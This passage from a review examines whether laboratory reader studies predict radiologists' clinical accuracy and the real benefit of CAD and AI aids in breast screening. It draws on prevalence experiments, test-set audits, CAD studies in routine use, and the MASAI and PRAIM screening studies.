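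Of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic, seven were found by all six laboratory readers, and each of the other eight was found by at least one. Being found by at least one reader is only weak evidence that a cancer was easy to see. If each reader independently had a 40% chance of finding it, there would still be a 95% chance that at least one of the six would. The seven cancers that all six readers found are stronger evidence. If each reader had an independent 88% chance of finding any given cancer, all six would find it 46% of the time, close to the observed seven out of 15 (47%). Many of the cancers missed in the clinic were therefore probably not especially hard to see.

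Evans and colleagues attribute the difference to prevalence, which was about 1% in the clinic and 50% in the laboratory. They acknowledge other differences between the two conditions. In the laboratory, the radiologists knew they were in a study and that no patient depended on them, and they read 100 cases in one sitting. Six radiologists took part in the laboratory, compared with 14 in the clinic. The pattern was the same when the researchers looked only at clinical readings by those six, but these made up only 41% of the clinical readings.

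They argue that any rival explanation must explain why radiologists miss more cancers when they believe they are doing their real job. Motivation should have the opposite effect, since people presumably try harder for a patient than for an experiment. This is a good argument against the idea that the radiologists were careless in the clinic. But false alarms have no consequences in a study, so radiologists would have reason to be more reluctant to call an image abnormal in the clinic even if cancer were equally common in both settings.

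An experiment that changed only prevalence would be very hard to run. Radiologists would notice at once if half the women in a screening clinic had cancer, and a laboratory session is too short to include enough cancers at a prevalence of 1%. Evans and colleagues suggest inserting cases among women who have been recalled for further tests, where cancer really is more common. That would keep the radiologists in the clinic but also change what they know about each woman.

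The inserted cases were not entirely typical of screening either. Radiologists recalled 20% of the healthy women, compared with about 8% in the US tomosynthesis data. One possible reason is that only 46% of the inserted cases came with earlier mammograms. The 30% miss rate is therefore a poor estimate of the rate in ordinary screening, even though it came from a working clinic.

### Scrutiny, surroundings, responses and prevalence

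In *Assessing reader performance in radiology, an imperfect science*, Soh, Lee and colleagues (2012) review how screening programmes assess their readers and name four threats to the external validity of test sets: scrutiny of the reader's actions, artificial surroundings, simplified response options and the prevalence of abnormality. The evidence is stronger for some of these threats than for others.

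The surroundings seem to matter least. The five Australian readers who read their sets both at work and in the laboratory matched their clinical decisions about equally well in the two places (W of 0.72 and 0.73), though a sample of five could have missed a modest effect. In *Radiologist Self-training*, Lewis, Borecky and colleagues (2022) examined 562 test readings by 335 Australian radiologists, who read either at their workplace or at a conference workshop, and found no significant difference overall between the two locations.

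Within that sample, radiologists who worked for the national screening programme had an average AUC of 0.87 at workshops and 0.82 at their workplaces, while the others did slightly better at their workplaces. But people chose where to take the test, and the keenest screening radiologists may be the ones who go to workshops. Lewis and colleagues found no significant difference between the two settings for 13 screening radiologists who had taken the test in both.

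Scrutiny is harder to study because it exists in both settings. Readers in a study know that someone will mark every answer, which could encourage more careful reading. Clinical readers face audits and limits on recalls. In *Radiologists' Performance at Reduced Recall Rates in Mammography*, five experienced readers recalled between 18.5% and 34.0% of the women in a laboratory set when they had no recall limit. The researchers suggest that the readers knew no patient would return for tests and may have expected a set enriched with cancers. The researchers had also removed the clinical history and earlier images, which may have made the readers recall more women to be safe. The set contained more cancers than a clinic would see, so some of the extra recalls were correct.

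Simplified responses are the easiest threat to generalisation to remove. Soh and colleagues kept the clinical response options in their 2013 study, so simplified responses can't explain their results. However, the radiologists in the study by Miglioretti and colleagues recorded only the most significant finding in each case. This loses little information in breast screening, where the main decision is whether to recall the woman, but it would lose much more in a chest CT with several findings that need different treatment.

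Missing information can be as important as any of these four. When Soh and colleagues withheld earlier mammograms, W fell to 0.69, and the readers' ratings differed more from their clinical ratings than in the other conditions (p < 0.001). But different readers took part with and without the earlier images, so differences between the groups could explain some of this. Individual readers' W values also overlapped a great deal, ranging from 0.64 to 0.72 without earlier images and from 0.63 to 0.78 with them.

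According to *Impact of Prior Mammograms on Radiologists and Radiographers' Detection*, most studies have found that earlier images raise specificity and reduce false positives without affecting sensitivity. This makes sense, since a spot that has looked the same for years is unlikely to be cancer. An experiment without earlier images will therefore tend to make radiologists look more prone to false positives than they are in the clinic. It may also exaggerate the value of an aid that reduces false positives, because earlier images might have prevented some of them anyway.

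### Test scores and clinical audit

A test could still be useful if it ranks radiologists correctly, even when they perform better or worse on it than in the clinic. Screening programmes rely on this. British readers take PERFORMS, which uses sets of 60 challenging cases, of which about 35% typically show cancer. The Australian scheme, BREAST, also uses 60 cases, 20 of which show cancer. Both give readers quick feedback on more cancers than many would see in a year of clinical work.

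The largest comparison with clinical results covers 452 readers in the English screening programme. *The relationship between mammography readers real-life performance and performance in a test-set* reports correlations between scores on the PERFORMS test set and three years of clinical data of 0.18 for cancer detection, 0.15 for recall rate and 0.26 for the share of recalled women who had cancer. All three are statistically significant but weak by ordinary standards, although the researchers call them strong. Test scores account for about 3% of the variation in clinical detection rates. Readers in the bottom fifth of the test would, on average, be about a quarter of a standard deviation below the mean clinical detection rate.

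The clinical figures are noisy. A reader who met the study's minimum of 4,500 women over three years would find about 35 cancers, and chance alone would move that number up or down by about six. Readers also serve different populations. The correlation between test performance and true clinical skill is therefore probably higher than 0.18, though the data don't show by how much.

The scheme is better at its main purpose, identifying readers in difficulty. Readers whose scores fell far below the rest in at least one test found 7.2 cancers per 1,000 women in the clinic, compared with 7.9 for the others. The low scorers recalled about as many women, but 14% of those they recalled had cancer, compared with 17% for the others. They found about 9% fewer cancers, which matters across a programme. But the difference of 0.7 per 1,000 is too small to judge any one reader reliably, because the chance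 variation for a reader with 4,500 women is about 1.3 per 1,000.

Smaller studies have produced both higher and lower correlations. In *Certain performance values arising from mammographic test set readings correlate well*, Soh, Lee and colleagues (2015) compared 20 radiologists' results on a 60-case test with two years of their audit data. Several audit measures correlated with how well the radiologists located cancers in the test, at 0.30 to 0.57, but none correlated with test specificity. With 20 radiologists, the 95% confidence interval for a correlation of 0.57 runs from about 0.2 to 0.8, and the interval for 0.30 includes zero.

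Rutter and Taplin, by contrast, found almost no correlation between readers' accuracy in the test and in the clinic (−0.025), although the interval was so wide (−0.48 to 0.45) that a moderate correlation remains possible. They measured accuracy separately from a reader's general readiness to call a mammogram positive, which had a correlation of 0.21 between the two settings. The correlation for specificity was 0.41. A test may therefore identify readers who recall many women but not those who are best at detecting cancer. The readers all worked for one organisation and often discussed difficult cases together, which may have made them too alike for a correlation in accuracy to show.

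Miglioretti and colleagues tested whether a better choice of cases would help. Across all five of their test sets, the correlations with clinical practice were 0.15 for sensitivity and 0.14 for specificity. The correlation for sensitivity rose to 0.46 in the sets with 15 mostly difficult cancers but was close to zero in the sets with 30 cancers. Difficult cancers should make a test more informative, because everyone finds the obvious ones. It is less clear why fewer cancers should help, since they make each reader's score less precise. The researchers calculated many correlations in small groups, so the result for the difficult sets needs repeating before anyone designs a test around it.

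Researchers now use these platforms to evaluate software as well as people. *Comparing Radiologists’ and Artificial Intelligence Performance Detecting Suspicious Microcalcifications on Screening Mammograms*, for example, used BREAST to compare radiologists with AI. If a set contains many cancers that radiologists missed in the clinic, using their original readings in such a comparison will understate their performance and make the software look better by comparison. Having radiologists read the set afresh removes most of this bias, but they then read under study conditions, which differ from those in the clinic.

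### From accuracy to the benefit of an aid

Nearly all of this evidence comes from mammography. Similar comparisons for chest or abdominal CT would have to account for many kinds of finding and a written report, and the laboratory effect could be larger in CT.

The comparisons also measure how well radiologists read, not how much an aid helps them. Knowing how the laboratory setting changes accuracy is not enough to work out how it changes the benefit of an aid. If software prevented half of a radiologist's misses, then at the miss rates Evans and colleagues measured, it would raise detection from 88% to 94% in the laboratory and from 70% to 85% in the clinic. The laboratory would therefore understate the benefit by more than half.

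But radiologists who are stricter in the clinic may also dismiss more of the software's marks. If the software prevented only a fifth of the misses there, the gain would be 6 percentage points in both settings, and if it prevented fewer, the gain would be larger in the laboratory than in the clinic. To find out, researchers would need to have the same radiologists read with and without the software in both settings.

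## AI support in reader studies, trials and routine screening

Software that marks suspicious spots has been in American clinics since 1998, when the Food and Drug Administration approved computer-aided detection (CAD) for mammography. Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, raised its payments for CAD in 2002. By 2008 radiologists were using it for 74% of Medicare patients' screening mammograms (Lehman, Wellman and colleagues, 2015, *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection*). CAD has therefore been in use long enough for researchers to compare the predictions of early studies with results in daily practice. Current AI is newer, but two very large studies of breast screening now allow a similar comparison.

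### What early studies promised for CAD

Some of the most optimistic predictions about computer-aided detection (CAD) came from studies in which nobody read a mammogram with the software. Brem, Baum and colleagues (2003), in *Improvement in sensitivity of screening mammography with computer-aided detection*, collected 377 mammograms that radiologists had called normal or benign 9 to 24 months before the woman's cancer diagnosis. Three other radiologists reviewed them, and the researchers calculated from their judgements that 123 of the cancers could have been found at the time. Based on how many missed cancers the software marked, they estimated that radiologists using CAD would have found 80 of the 123, raising sensitivity from 75.4% to 91.4%.

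This assumes that radiologists act on every correct mark. If they acted on one in three, they would find about 27 extra cancers instead of 80, and sensitivity would be 81%. Nishikawa, Schmidt and Linver (2012), in *Clinically missed cancer*, found that CAD reduced radiologists' errors, but that the radiologists ignored more than two-thirds of its prompts.

Freer and Ulissey tested CAD in a working clinic, where radiologists recorded a decision before looking at the CAD marks. According to *Modern Breast Cancer Detection*, the radiologists found 41 of 49 cancers unaided. With the marks, they found 19.5% more cancers, and the recall rate rose from 6.5% to 7.7%. But this design can hardly show harm, because the second look mostly adds recalls to the first. If radiologists read less carefully when they know that marks are coming, the study will also credit the marks with cancers that the radiologists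 would otherwise have found themselves.

In *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD) of interval cancers at prior negative screening mammograms*, 19 radiologists read the same 120 mammograms with and without CAD, including 31 from women whose cancer appeared between screening rounds. With CAD, they recalled 42% of the women with cancer instead of 32%, but also 24% of the healthy women instead of 17%. Their d′ was about 0.5 in both conditions. CAD made the radiologists more willing to recall women, which alone would account for the extra cancers.

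In a larger British study, 50 readers judged 180 cases, 60 of them with cancer, both with and without the widely used ImageChecker system. Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues (2013), who reanalysed the data in *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions*, report that the original study found no significant change in sensitivity or specificity.

### CAD in routine use

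In 2007 a team led by Joshua Fenton reported that CAD had not improved diagnostic accuracy at the American sites that used it (described in *Study finds that CAD improves mammography's sensitivity*, on the radiology news site AuntMinnie). At seven facilities that adopted the CAD system ImageChecker, specificity fell from 90.2% to 87.2% and the biopsy rate rose by a fifth. Sensitivity rose from 80.4% to 84.0%, but the rise could easily be due to chance, because only 156 women screened with CAD had cancer.

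These figures give a d′ of about 2.1 both before and after CAD was introduced. As in the study of 19 radiologists, CAD seems to have made readers more lenient without making them better at separating cancer from normal tissue. When Fenton's team compared all 43 facilities in the study and adjusted for differences among the women and among the radiologists, the AUC was lower with CAD (0.87) than without it (0.92).

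However, a study by Gromet's group, the main subject of the AuntMinnie article, found that CAD raised the sensitivity of a single reader with only a small increase in recalls.

Lehman and colleagues compared 495,818 digital mammography examinations read with CAD against 129,807 read without it, all between 2003 and 2009.

| | With CAD | Without CAD |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 85.3% | 87.3% |
| Specificity | 91.6% | 91.4% |
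| Cancers found per 1,000 examinations | 4.1 | 4.1 |
| Ductal carcinoma in situ found per 1,000 | 1.2 | 0.9 |

Ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS) was the only kind of cancer that radiologists found more often with CAD. DCIS is an early form of cancer confined to the milk ducts, and some of it would never become dangerous. Leaving out each radiologist's first year with the software didn't change the results, so inexperience doesn't explain the lack of benefit.

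Among the 107 radiologists who read examinations both with and without CAD, sensitivity was 83.3% with it and 89.6% without it. Lehman and colleagues advise caution about this result because it comes from a subgroup. These radiologists also used CAD for most of their examinations, and those they read without it may have come from different clinics with different patients.

An English trial, *Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography* (2008), tested whether CAD could replace a second reader. One reader with CAD found 198 of 227 cancers, with a recall rate of 3.9%, while two readers without it found 199, with a recall rate of 3.4%. This is a good result for a service short of readers. But nobody read alone without CAD, so the trial can't show how much CAD added to a single reader's performance.

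### Why the predicted gains did not appear

One explanation is the number of false marks. Lehman and colleagues consider an optimistic case in which CAD helps radiologists find one more cancer per 1,000 women, an improvement of about 20%. The software would place 2,000 to 4,000 false marks for that one useful mark. The radiologist would have to dismiss the false marks and still act on the useful one.

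In an enriched set where half of the 1,000 women had cancer, the same software would provide roughly 90 useful marks, or one for every 20 to 45 false ones, so radiologists would have much better reason to take a mark seriously. A calculation like the one by Brem and colleagues leaves out the false marks.

Radiologists could also cancel out the benefit by ignoring correct marks or by assuming that unmarked tissue is normal. Lehman and colleagues cite a large reader study by Taplin and colleagues in which radiologists were less likely to call a visible, non-calcified cancer abnormal if CAD had left it unmarked.

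The software was also often wrong. In the study of 19 radiologists, it marked only 16 of the 31 cancers and wrongly marked 73 of the 89 healthy women's mammograms. Better software should help, although the move from film to digital images between Fenton's study and Lehman's brought no visible gain.

Some of the disagreement comes from study design. The American studies were observational, and clinics that bought CAD may have differed from the others in ways nobody recorded. Those differences could have hidden a modest benefit, but they are less likely to have hidden a 20% increase in cancer detection across half a million examinations.

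Laboratory results for CAD were mixed, although its failure in the clinic is sometimes taken as proof that laboratory results don't carry over. The largest predictions of benefit came from counting CAD's marks on missed cancers. When people read the same cases with and without CAD, the British study found no average benefit, and in the study of 19 radiologists, readers found more cancers with CAD but also raised more false alarms. Lehman and colleagues also cite a large reader study of digital mammograms in which CAD had no effect on radiologists' decisions. The results of these reader studies were much closer to what happened in practice than the predictions based on counting marks.

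### Reader studies of current AI

Current products use neural networks trained on very large image collections and generally outperform older CAD when tested alone. This does not establish that people read better with them. Readers' sensitivity can also improve because they change their criterion for calling an image abnormal.

Matsumoto and colleagues also measured how accurately their three radiologists found nodules on 180 chest radiographs, two-thirds of which had one. The researchers made the simulated AI boxes by hand to have exactly 80% sensitivity and specificity, and told the radiologists those figures. All three found more of the correctly marked nodules when the boxes were shown, but their results across the whole set varied. The AUCs in the table are estimated from each reader's sensitivity and specificity under the bell-curve model.

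| Reader | Sensitivity, without → with boxes | Specificity, without → with boxes | Estimated AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67.5% → 80.8% | 95.0% → 76.7% | 0.93 → 0.87 |
| 2 | 79.2% → 80.8% | 63.3% → 81.7% | 0.79 → 0.90 |
| 3 | 60.0% → 79.2% | 96.7% → 86.7% | 0.93 → 0.91 |

The average AUC hardly changed with the boxes. Readers 1 and 3 found many more nodules with them but also raised many more false alarms, and their estimated AUCs fell. Reader 2 improved a great deal by agreeing with the boxes on 95% of the images, and ended up with almost the same sensitivity and specificity as the boxes.

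Three readers are too few to show how AI affects radiologists in general. All three read with the boxes first, so practice may explain some of their better specificity without them. Reader 1 made 11 new false alarms on normal images that had no box, and these are hard to attribute to the boxes.

*Effect of Reporting Mode and Clinical Experience on Radiologists' Gaze and Image Analysis Behavior* (Khoobi, von der Stueck and colleagues, 2025) tested AI on cases that could have several findings. Six trainee radiologists and two medical students read 35 bedside chest radiographs from intensive care. They had to report the presence and severity of an enlarged heart, lung congestion, fluid around the lungs, clouding of the lungs and partial lung collapse. They did this in free text, in an empty template and in a template already filled in by AI.

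Khoobi and colleagues measured agreement with a panel of six experts using kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.58 for free text, 0.60 for the empty template and 0.71 for the AI's template. Comparing the two templates is the fair test of the AI. Reporting time also fell, from 37 seconds with the empty template to 25 seconds with the AI's.

The AI alone scored 0.81, so the readers must have lost some of its benefit by overruling it in some cases where it was right. But the AI was trained on more than 120,000 radiographs taken at the same hospital and might do worse elsewhere, and readers who accepted all its outputs would have no protection against its errors.

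This experiment is closer to ordinary chest reading than a search for one nodule is, because readers had to give an answer for each finding on a list. But the list was short and the AI covered all of it, so the experiment can't show whether a prefilled template makes readers less likely to notice a finding that isn't on it.

### The Swedish randomised trial

The Swedish MASAI trial, with about 106,000 women, is the largest randomised test of current AI in breast screening. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report its final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*.

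In the control group, two radiologists read every examination. In the AI group, software called Transpara first scored each examination from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10 (*Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading of mammograms*). The radiologists in the AI group also had the software's help in detecting cancers.

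| | AI group | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

Interval cancers, which appear between screening rounds or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening, were 12% less common in the AI group. The 95% confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more, so the difference could be due to chance. The trial met its aim of showing that the AI group did not have many more interval cancers.

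The increase in sensitivity was statistically significant (p = 0.031), but sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by the total of screen-detected and interval cancers. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* gives detection rates of 6.4 per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without. With that higher detection rate but the control group's rate of interval cancers, the AI group's sensitivity would still have been about 78%. Roughly two-thirds of the improvement therefore comes from finding more cancers at screening, and the rest from having fewer interval cancers.

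Per 1,000 women, the AI group had 1.4 more cancers found at screening but only 0.2 fewer interval cancers, so most of the extra cancers evidently would not have caused symptoms within two years. Some would have been found at the next screening, and finding them earlier may help those women. Others might never have caused harm. The European panel considers earlier detection the more likely explanation, since most of the extra cancers were small and invasive. Later screening rounds should give a better answer, because the AI group should then have fewer cancers if the extra ones were merely found early.

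The trial doesn't directly test the benefit of marks on an image, because most examinations in the AI group also had one reader instead of two, which cut the reading workload by 44%. Removing a reader should lower sensitivity, so the software may have helped each radiologist more than the overall result suggests.

But sorting the examinations could have helped too. A radiologist who opens an examination with a score of 10 knows that cancer is much more likely than usual. In the experiments on rare targets, people missed a smaller share of targets when targets appeared more often. The radiologists might have found some of the extra cancers from the score alone, without the marks. To separate these effects, a trial would need to show the marks to only one group and keep the number of readers and the sorting the same across groups.

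Some other studies do not show AI marks to radiologists. In the Swedish ScreenTrustCAD study, for example, two radiologists read without seeing the AI's results, and examinations with a high AI score went to a consensus meeting even if neither radiologist had found them suspicious, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*. The study provides good evidence about AI as an extra reader, but little about how radiologists respond to AI results on the screen.

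### AI in the German screening programme

The PRAIM study comes closer to testing AI as an aid, because two radiologists read every examination whether or not AI was used. It included 461,818 women and 119 radiologists at 12 German sites (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025, *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*).

The software, Vara MG, tagged examinations that looked clearly normal and had a "safety net" for those that looked highly suspicious. The radiologist first read the examination without marks. If the radiologist then called a highly suspicious examination normal, the software showed an alert with the suspicious area marked, and the radiologist had to accept or reject it.

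After statistical adjustment, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women when using AI and 5.7 without it, an increase of 17.6% (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). Recall rates were almost the same, at 37.4 per 1,000 with AI and 38.3 without.

The safety net explains much of this. It appeared in 2,233 of the 260,739 examinations in the AI group. Radiologists changed their decision in 1,077 of these, and 204 of those women had cancer. That is about 0.8 cancers per 1,000 examinations, or most of the estimated gain of 1.0. Eisemann and colleagues say that these cancers would otherwise have been missed, though the second radiologist might have caught a few. There was about one cancer for every 11 alerts, whereas older CAD placed thousands of false marks for each extra cancer even in the optimistic case. The two figures count different things, but that alone cannot explain such a large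 difference.

The study's weak point is that the radiologists chose when to use the AI. Some saw the "normal" tag in their worklist, read those examinations in the AI viewer and switched to their usual software for the rest. This left more suspicious examinations in the control group. Before adjustment, the detection rates were 6.4 and 6.0 per 1,000, a difference of only about 7%.

Eisemann and colleagues adjusted for the AI's prediction and for which pair of radiologists read the examination. They also ran a placebo analysis to check whether the same method would show a benefit where there was none, and found a difference of only 0.8%. This makes a large error less likely. Still, the estimated size of the benefit depends on a statistical model that they adopted after discovering the problem, while the Swedish result rests on random assignment.

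DCIS accounts for 0.6 of the one extra cancer detected per 1,000, and the increase in invasive cancer was not statistically significant. Older CAD showed a similar pattern. In the Swedish trial, by contrast, sensitivity improved for invasive cancer but not for cancer in situ. Eisemann and colleagues had not yet counted interval cancers, so they couldn't say how many of the additional cancers would have appeared before the next screening.

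The "normal" tags also separated examinations with very different cancer rates. In the AI group, examinations tagged normal had about 0.13 detected cancers per 1,000, and the others had nearly 16. Radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on a tagged examination and 30 seconds on one that the AI had left unclassified. Much of AI's role in screening is therefore to guide how radiologists divide their time, and a laboratory study with marks on every case doesn't measure this.

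### When the software is wrong

Researchers call over-reliance on software automation bias, and most of the evidence for it comes from the laboratory.

Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004), in *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*, gave 20 British readers 60 cases with CAD. Thirty cases had cancer, and CAD failed to mark it correctly in 20 of those. The readers had used the same system in an earlier study, where it missed only about a third of cancers, and the researchers designed the new set so that the readers wouldn't notice the change. The readers found just 52% of the cancers.

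To check whether the cases were just hard, the researchers then gave them to 19 other readers without CAD. These readers found significantly more of the cancers, and the difference was largest for the ones that CAD had missed. This suggests that the absence of CAD marks misled the first group. But the researchers could not assign readers at random, and 12 of the 20 readers with CAD were radiologists, compared with 6 of the 19 without it.

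In the chest experiment by Matsumoto and colleagues, the effect was strong in Reader 2. This radiologist found 8 of 12 nodules without the software but only 2 with it, when the software placed no box anywhere on the image. On 12 normal images with a false box, the same radiologist was right 7 times without the software and twice with it. The other two readers showed little sign of the effect, and both did slightly better on the 12 unmarked nodules in the session with boxes.

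The set of cases used by Alberdi and colleagues contained far more software errors than a clinic would see, so its average result exaggerates the harm. It may not exaggerate the harm in the cases where the software fails, because radiologists might trust software even more after years in which it has usually been right. The overall effect in the clinic depends on how often the software misses a cancer and how much a missing mark lowers the radiologist's chance of finding it.

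The evidence from practice is weaker. The lower sensitivity with CAD among Lehman's 107 radiologists could be due to automation bias or to other causes. In PRAIM, radiologists rejected more than half of the safety net's alerts. The "normal" tags are a better place to look for over-reliance, because they indicate that there is nothing to find.

Among examinations tagged normal, radiologists found 1.3 cancers per 10,000 in the AI group and 2.3 in the control group. Over-reliance on the tags would produce a difference like this. However, there were only 45 such cancers, and the radiologists sent about the same share of tagged examinations to a consensus meeting in both groups (5.2% and 5.1%). They also chose which viewer to use, sometimes after seeing the tag. The figures are a reason to check the interval cancers among these women, but they don't show that the tags caused anyone to miss a cancer.

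Radiologists also make the opposite mistake of ignoring software when it is right, both in the laboratory and in practice. Khoobi's readers did worse with the AI than the AI did alone. In the trauma study, radiologists who could consult AI missed 57 fractures that it had detected.

The order of reading probably affects both mistakes. In PRAIM, the radiologist had to commit to an answer before any marks appeared, which Eisemann and colleagues believe limits automation bias. This is plausible, and Kunar's experiments with untrained people gave it some support for misplaced marks. But PRAIM had no group that saw the marks from the start. Alberdi's readers were also told to look at the films before the marks. This did not obviously protect them, although nothing forced them to record an answer first.

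### Which readers benefit

Opposite effects in different readers can cancel out in an average. Povyakalo and colleagues looked for such effects in the British data, where each of the 50 readers had judged every case with and without CAD. They used the readings without CAD to rate how well each reader separated cancers from normal cases, and rated each cancer's difficulty by how many of those readings missed it.

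For the 44 weaker readers, CAD raised sensitivity on the 45 easier cancers by 1.6 percentage points. For the 6 strongest readers, it lowered sensitivity on the 15 hardest cancers by 14.5 points (95% confidence interval 3.4 to 25.7). The researchers suggest that CAD helps readers find cancers they should have seen anyway and misleads the best readers on cancers the software also misses.

Regression to the mean could explain much of the second result. The six strongest readers were identified by their performance in the session without CAD, when some of them probably had good luck with difficult cancers. Those readers would be expected to find fewer of the same cancers the next time, with or without CAD. Povyakalo and colleagues doubt that this had much effect, because readers' overall ability was not significantly correlated with their sensitivity (p = 0.08), but the correlation was close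 to significant, so this is weak evidence against regression to the mean. They also chose the cut-offs between groups after looking at the results, and the original study had found no evidence that CAD affected able and less able readers differently.

Other laboratory studies also found differences between readers, but had different results on who gains most. In Khoobi's experiment, novices became more accurate, while the more experienced trainees stayed about the same. In the study of 19 radiologists, 17 found more cancers with CAD, and their relative gains ranged from 11% to 88%. Much of that spread could be chance, since each radiologist saw only 31 cancers. Matsumoto and colleagues cite work by Yu and colleagues showing that the effects of AI vary between radiologists and between tasks, and by Dratsch and colleagues suggesting that experience does not protect against automation bias.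 Seniority alone may therefore be a poor guide to who should use the software.

There is less evidence from routine practice. Eisemann and colleagues compared groups of women and found that cancer detection rose by 12% to 23% with AI support across age groups, breast densities and screening rounds. These results don't show whether all 119 radiologists improved, or a few improved a lot while others got worse.

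Eye tracking might eventually explain some of these differences. The chest and mammography experiments described earlier gave conflicting results on whether AI marks make readers look at more or less of the image. In Khoobi's experiment, eye movements did not differ significantly between the empty template and the AI-filled one, even though accuracy did. With eight readers, the experiment could have missed a modest difference in eye movements. But AI may sometimes change what readers decide about a spot more than where they look. All of this work was done in the laboratory, and nobody yet knows whether radiologists who have used AI for years search in the same way.

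### Predicted and observed benefits for the same products

It is only fair to compare a prediction with a result if both concern the same software. Three products allow some version of this.

| Product | Earlier evidence | Result in screening | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageChecker (older CAD) | 50 British readers: no significant change in sensitivity or specificity | Fenton's seven US facilities: more false alarms, no significant change in sensitivity | Agree that there is no clear gain in sensitivity; more harm in practice |
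| Transpara 1.7 | Gave its highest score to 45% of interval cancers on Norwegian screening mammograms | MASAI: 12% fewer interval cancers, not significant | Same direction, much smaller effect |
| Vara MG | Retrospective analysis: AI and radiologists together did better than either alone | PRAIM: 17.6% more cancers found, similar recall rate | Same direction; sizes not comparable |

Only the ImageChecker row compares people using the software in a study with people using it in practice. The predictions for the two newer products come from running the software on old mammograms, which is closer to what Brem and colleagues did for CAD.

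The Transpara row shows why such predictions tend to be too high. If radiologists had acted correctly on every interval cancer with the highest score, interval cancers would have fallen by 45%, which is outside the trial's confidence interval. But a high score does not guarantee that the software marked the right spot or that the radiologist recalls the woman. Lång, Hofvind and colleagues (2021), in *Can artificial intelligence reduce the interval cancer rate in mammography screening?*, therefore also checked whether the AI had located the cancer, and had two radiologists judge whether anything was visible on the earlier mammogram. A stricter count like this should give a smaller, more realistic prediction. Eisemann and colleagues cite estimates that AI detects 20% to 40% of the interval cancers that are visible in hindsight, and many interval cancers are not visible even then.

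The agreement in direction is encouraging, but it is weaker evidence than it looks. A screening programme is unlikely to try a product on 100,000 women if the product did badly in earlier tests, so trials seldom show whether poor early results were wrong. This selection also means the benefit is likely to be smaller in trials than in earlier tests, since some products will have reached a trial partly through lucky early results.

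The workflows also differ too much to attribute the results to the software alone. Transpara assigned each examination to one reader or two, while Vara MG kept two readers and showed its marks only after the radiologist had decided. Either product might do better or worse in the other programme's workflow. Both programmes also screen for one disease, normally with two readers. A chest CT read by one radiologist could leave more misses for AI to prevent, but the AI would also have to cover many more kinds of abnormality.

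A single AI product can also change over time. The German software had ten updates during the study, including three to its AI models. In the Norwegian data, Transpara 2.1 gave the highest score to 93.5% of screen-detected cancers, compared with 87.1% for version 1.7. Radiologists had already found those cancers without the software. For interval cancers, the share went from 45.0% to 44.5%.

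## How to weigh a laboratory result when judging AI support

A laboratory study can be badly wrong about how accurate radiologists are and still be right about how much AI helps them. Suppose radiologists in the clinic score U without the software and A with it, and reading in a study shifts those scores by u and a. The study then measures a benefit of:

(A + a) − (U + u) = (A − U) + (a − u)

The true benefit is A − U. If the laboratory shifts both scores equally, a − u is zero and the measured benefit is correct. For example, a poor monitor that lowers readers' AUC by 0.05 both with and without the software does not change the measured benefit. The measured benefit is wrong when a condition affects one score more than the other, which statisticians call an interaction. If students follow AI marks more readily than radiologists do, testing students raises a but not u, and the study overestimates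 the benefit.

Whether two shifts are equal also depends on the measure. Suppose software raises d′ by 0.5 on both hard and easy cases. On hard cases, where d′ is 1 without the software, the AUC rises from 0.76 to 0.86. On easy cases, where d′ is 3 without it, the AUC rises only from 0.98 to 0.99. A study that measures AUC on easy cases can therefore make useful software appear to have almost no effect.

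### Film and digital mammograms in five reader studies

The best evidence on whether laboratory comparisons carry over to clinical reading comes from a project led by US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) scientists. In *Impact of Prevalence and Case Distribution in Lab-based Diagnostic Imaging Studies*, Gallas, Chen and colleagues (2019) used mammograms from DMIST, a trial comparing digital mammography with film in 49,528 women. They ran five reader studies, each with 20 radiologists. The studies differed in the share of women with cancer and in how suspicious the healthy women's mammograms looked. All the women had dense breasts, a group for whom the trial had found digital images clearly better.

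| Study | Prevalence | AUC, film | AUC, digital | Digital minus film (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly unsuspicious healthy cases | 10.6% | 0.73 | 0.70 | −0.029 (−0.078 to 0.021) |
| Mostly unsuspicious healthy cases | 26.6% | 0.73 | 0.72 | −0.005 (−0.054 to 0.043) |
| Mostly unsuspicious healthy cases | 45.6% | 0.74 | 0.71 | −0.025 (−0.075 to 0.024) |
| Suspicious healthy cases | 26.1% | 0.68 | 0.65 | −0.024 (−0.060 to 0.013) |
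| Suspicious healthy cases | 45.2% | 0.68 | 0.63 | −0.047 (−0.093 to −0.001) |
| DMIST trial | 0.8% | 0.68 | 0.78 | +0.110 (0.04 to 0.18) |

The five laboratory rows support trusting comparisons. Suspicious healthy cases lowered the AUC by 0.05 to 0.08 for both film and digital images, but the difference between the two hardly changed. That difference also changed little when prevalence varied fourfold. Absolute figures were much less stable. With digital images, radiologists correctly cleared 61% of healthy women at the lowest prevalence and 53% at the highest, compared with 91% in the trial.

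This stability is only approximate. Each difference is uncertain by four or five hundredths either way, so a change about as large as many of the benefits that studies report for AI could have gone undetected.

The last row is the best evidence against trusting comparisons. None of the five studies found the advantage for digital images that the trial had found, and the gap is too large to be due to chance. Gallas and colleagues attribute it to differences in image processing and statistical analysis. They had the original films, but they had to reprocess the digital images with another company's program and show them on uncalibrated monitors. This could have made the digital images worse without affecting the films, and an interaction like that makes a comparison unreliable.

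It can't be the whole explanation, because film also scored higher in the laboratory than in the trial. The trial pooled ratings from many radiologists, which can lower an AUC. Its result for dense breasts may also have been somewhat too large, because the researchers picked out that group for its significant result. Still, all five studies used the same reprocessed images, so they would have agreed even if the processing had made all of them wrong.

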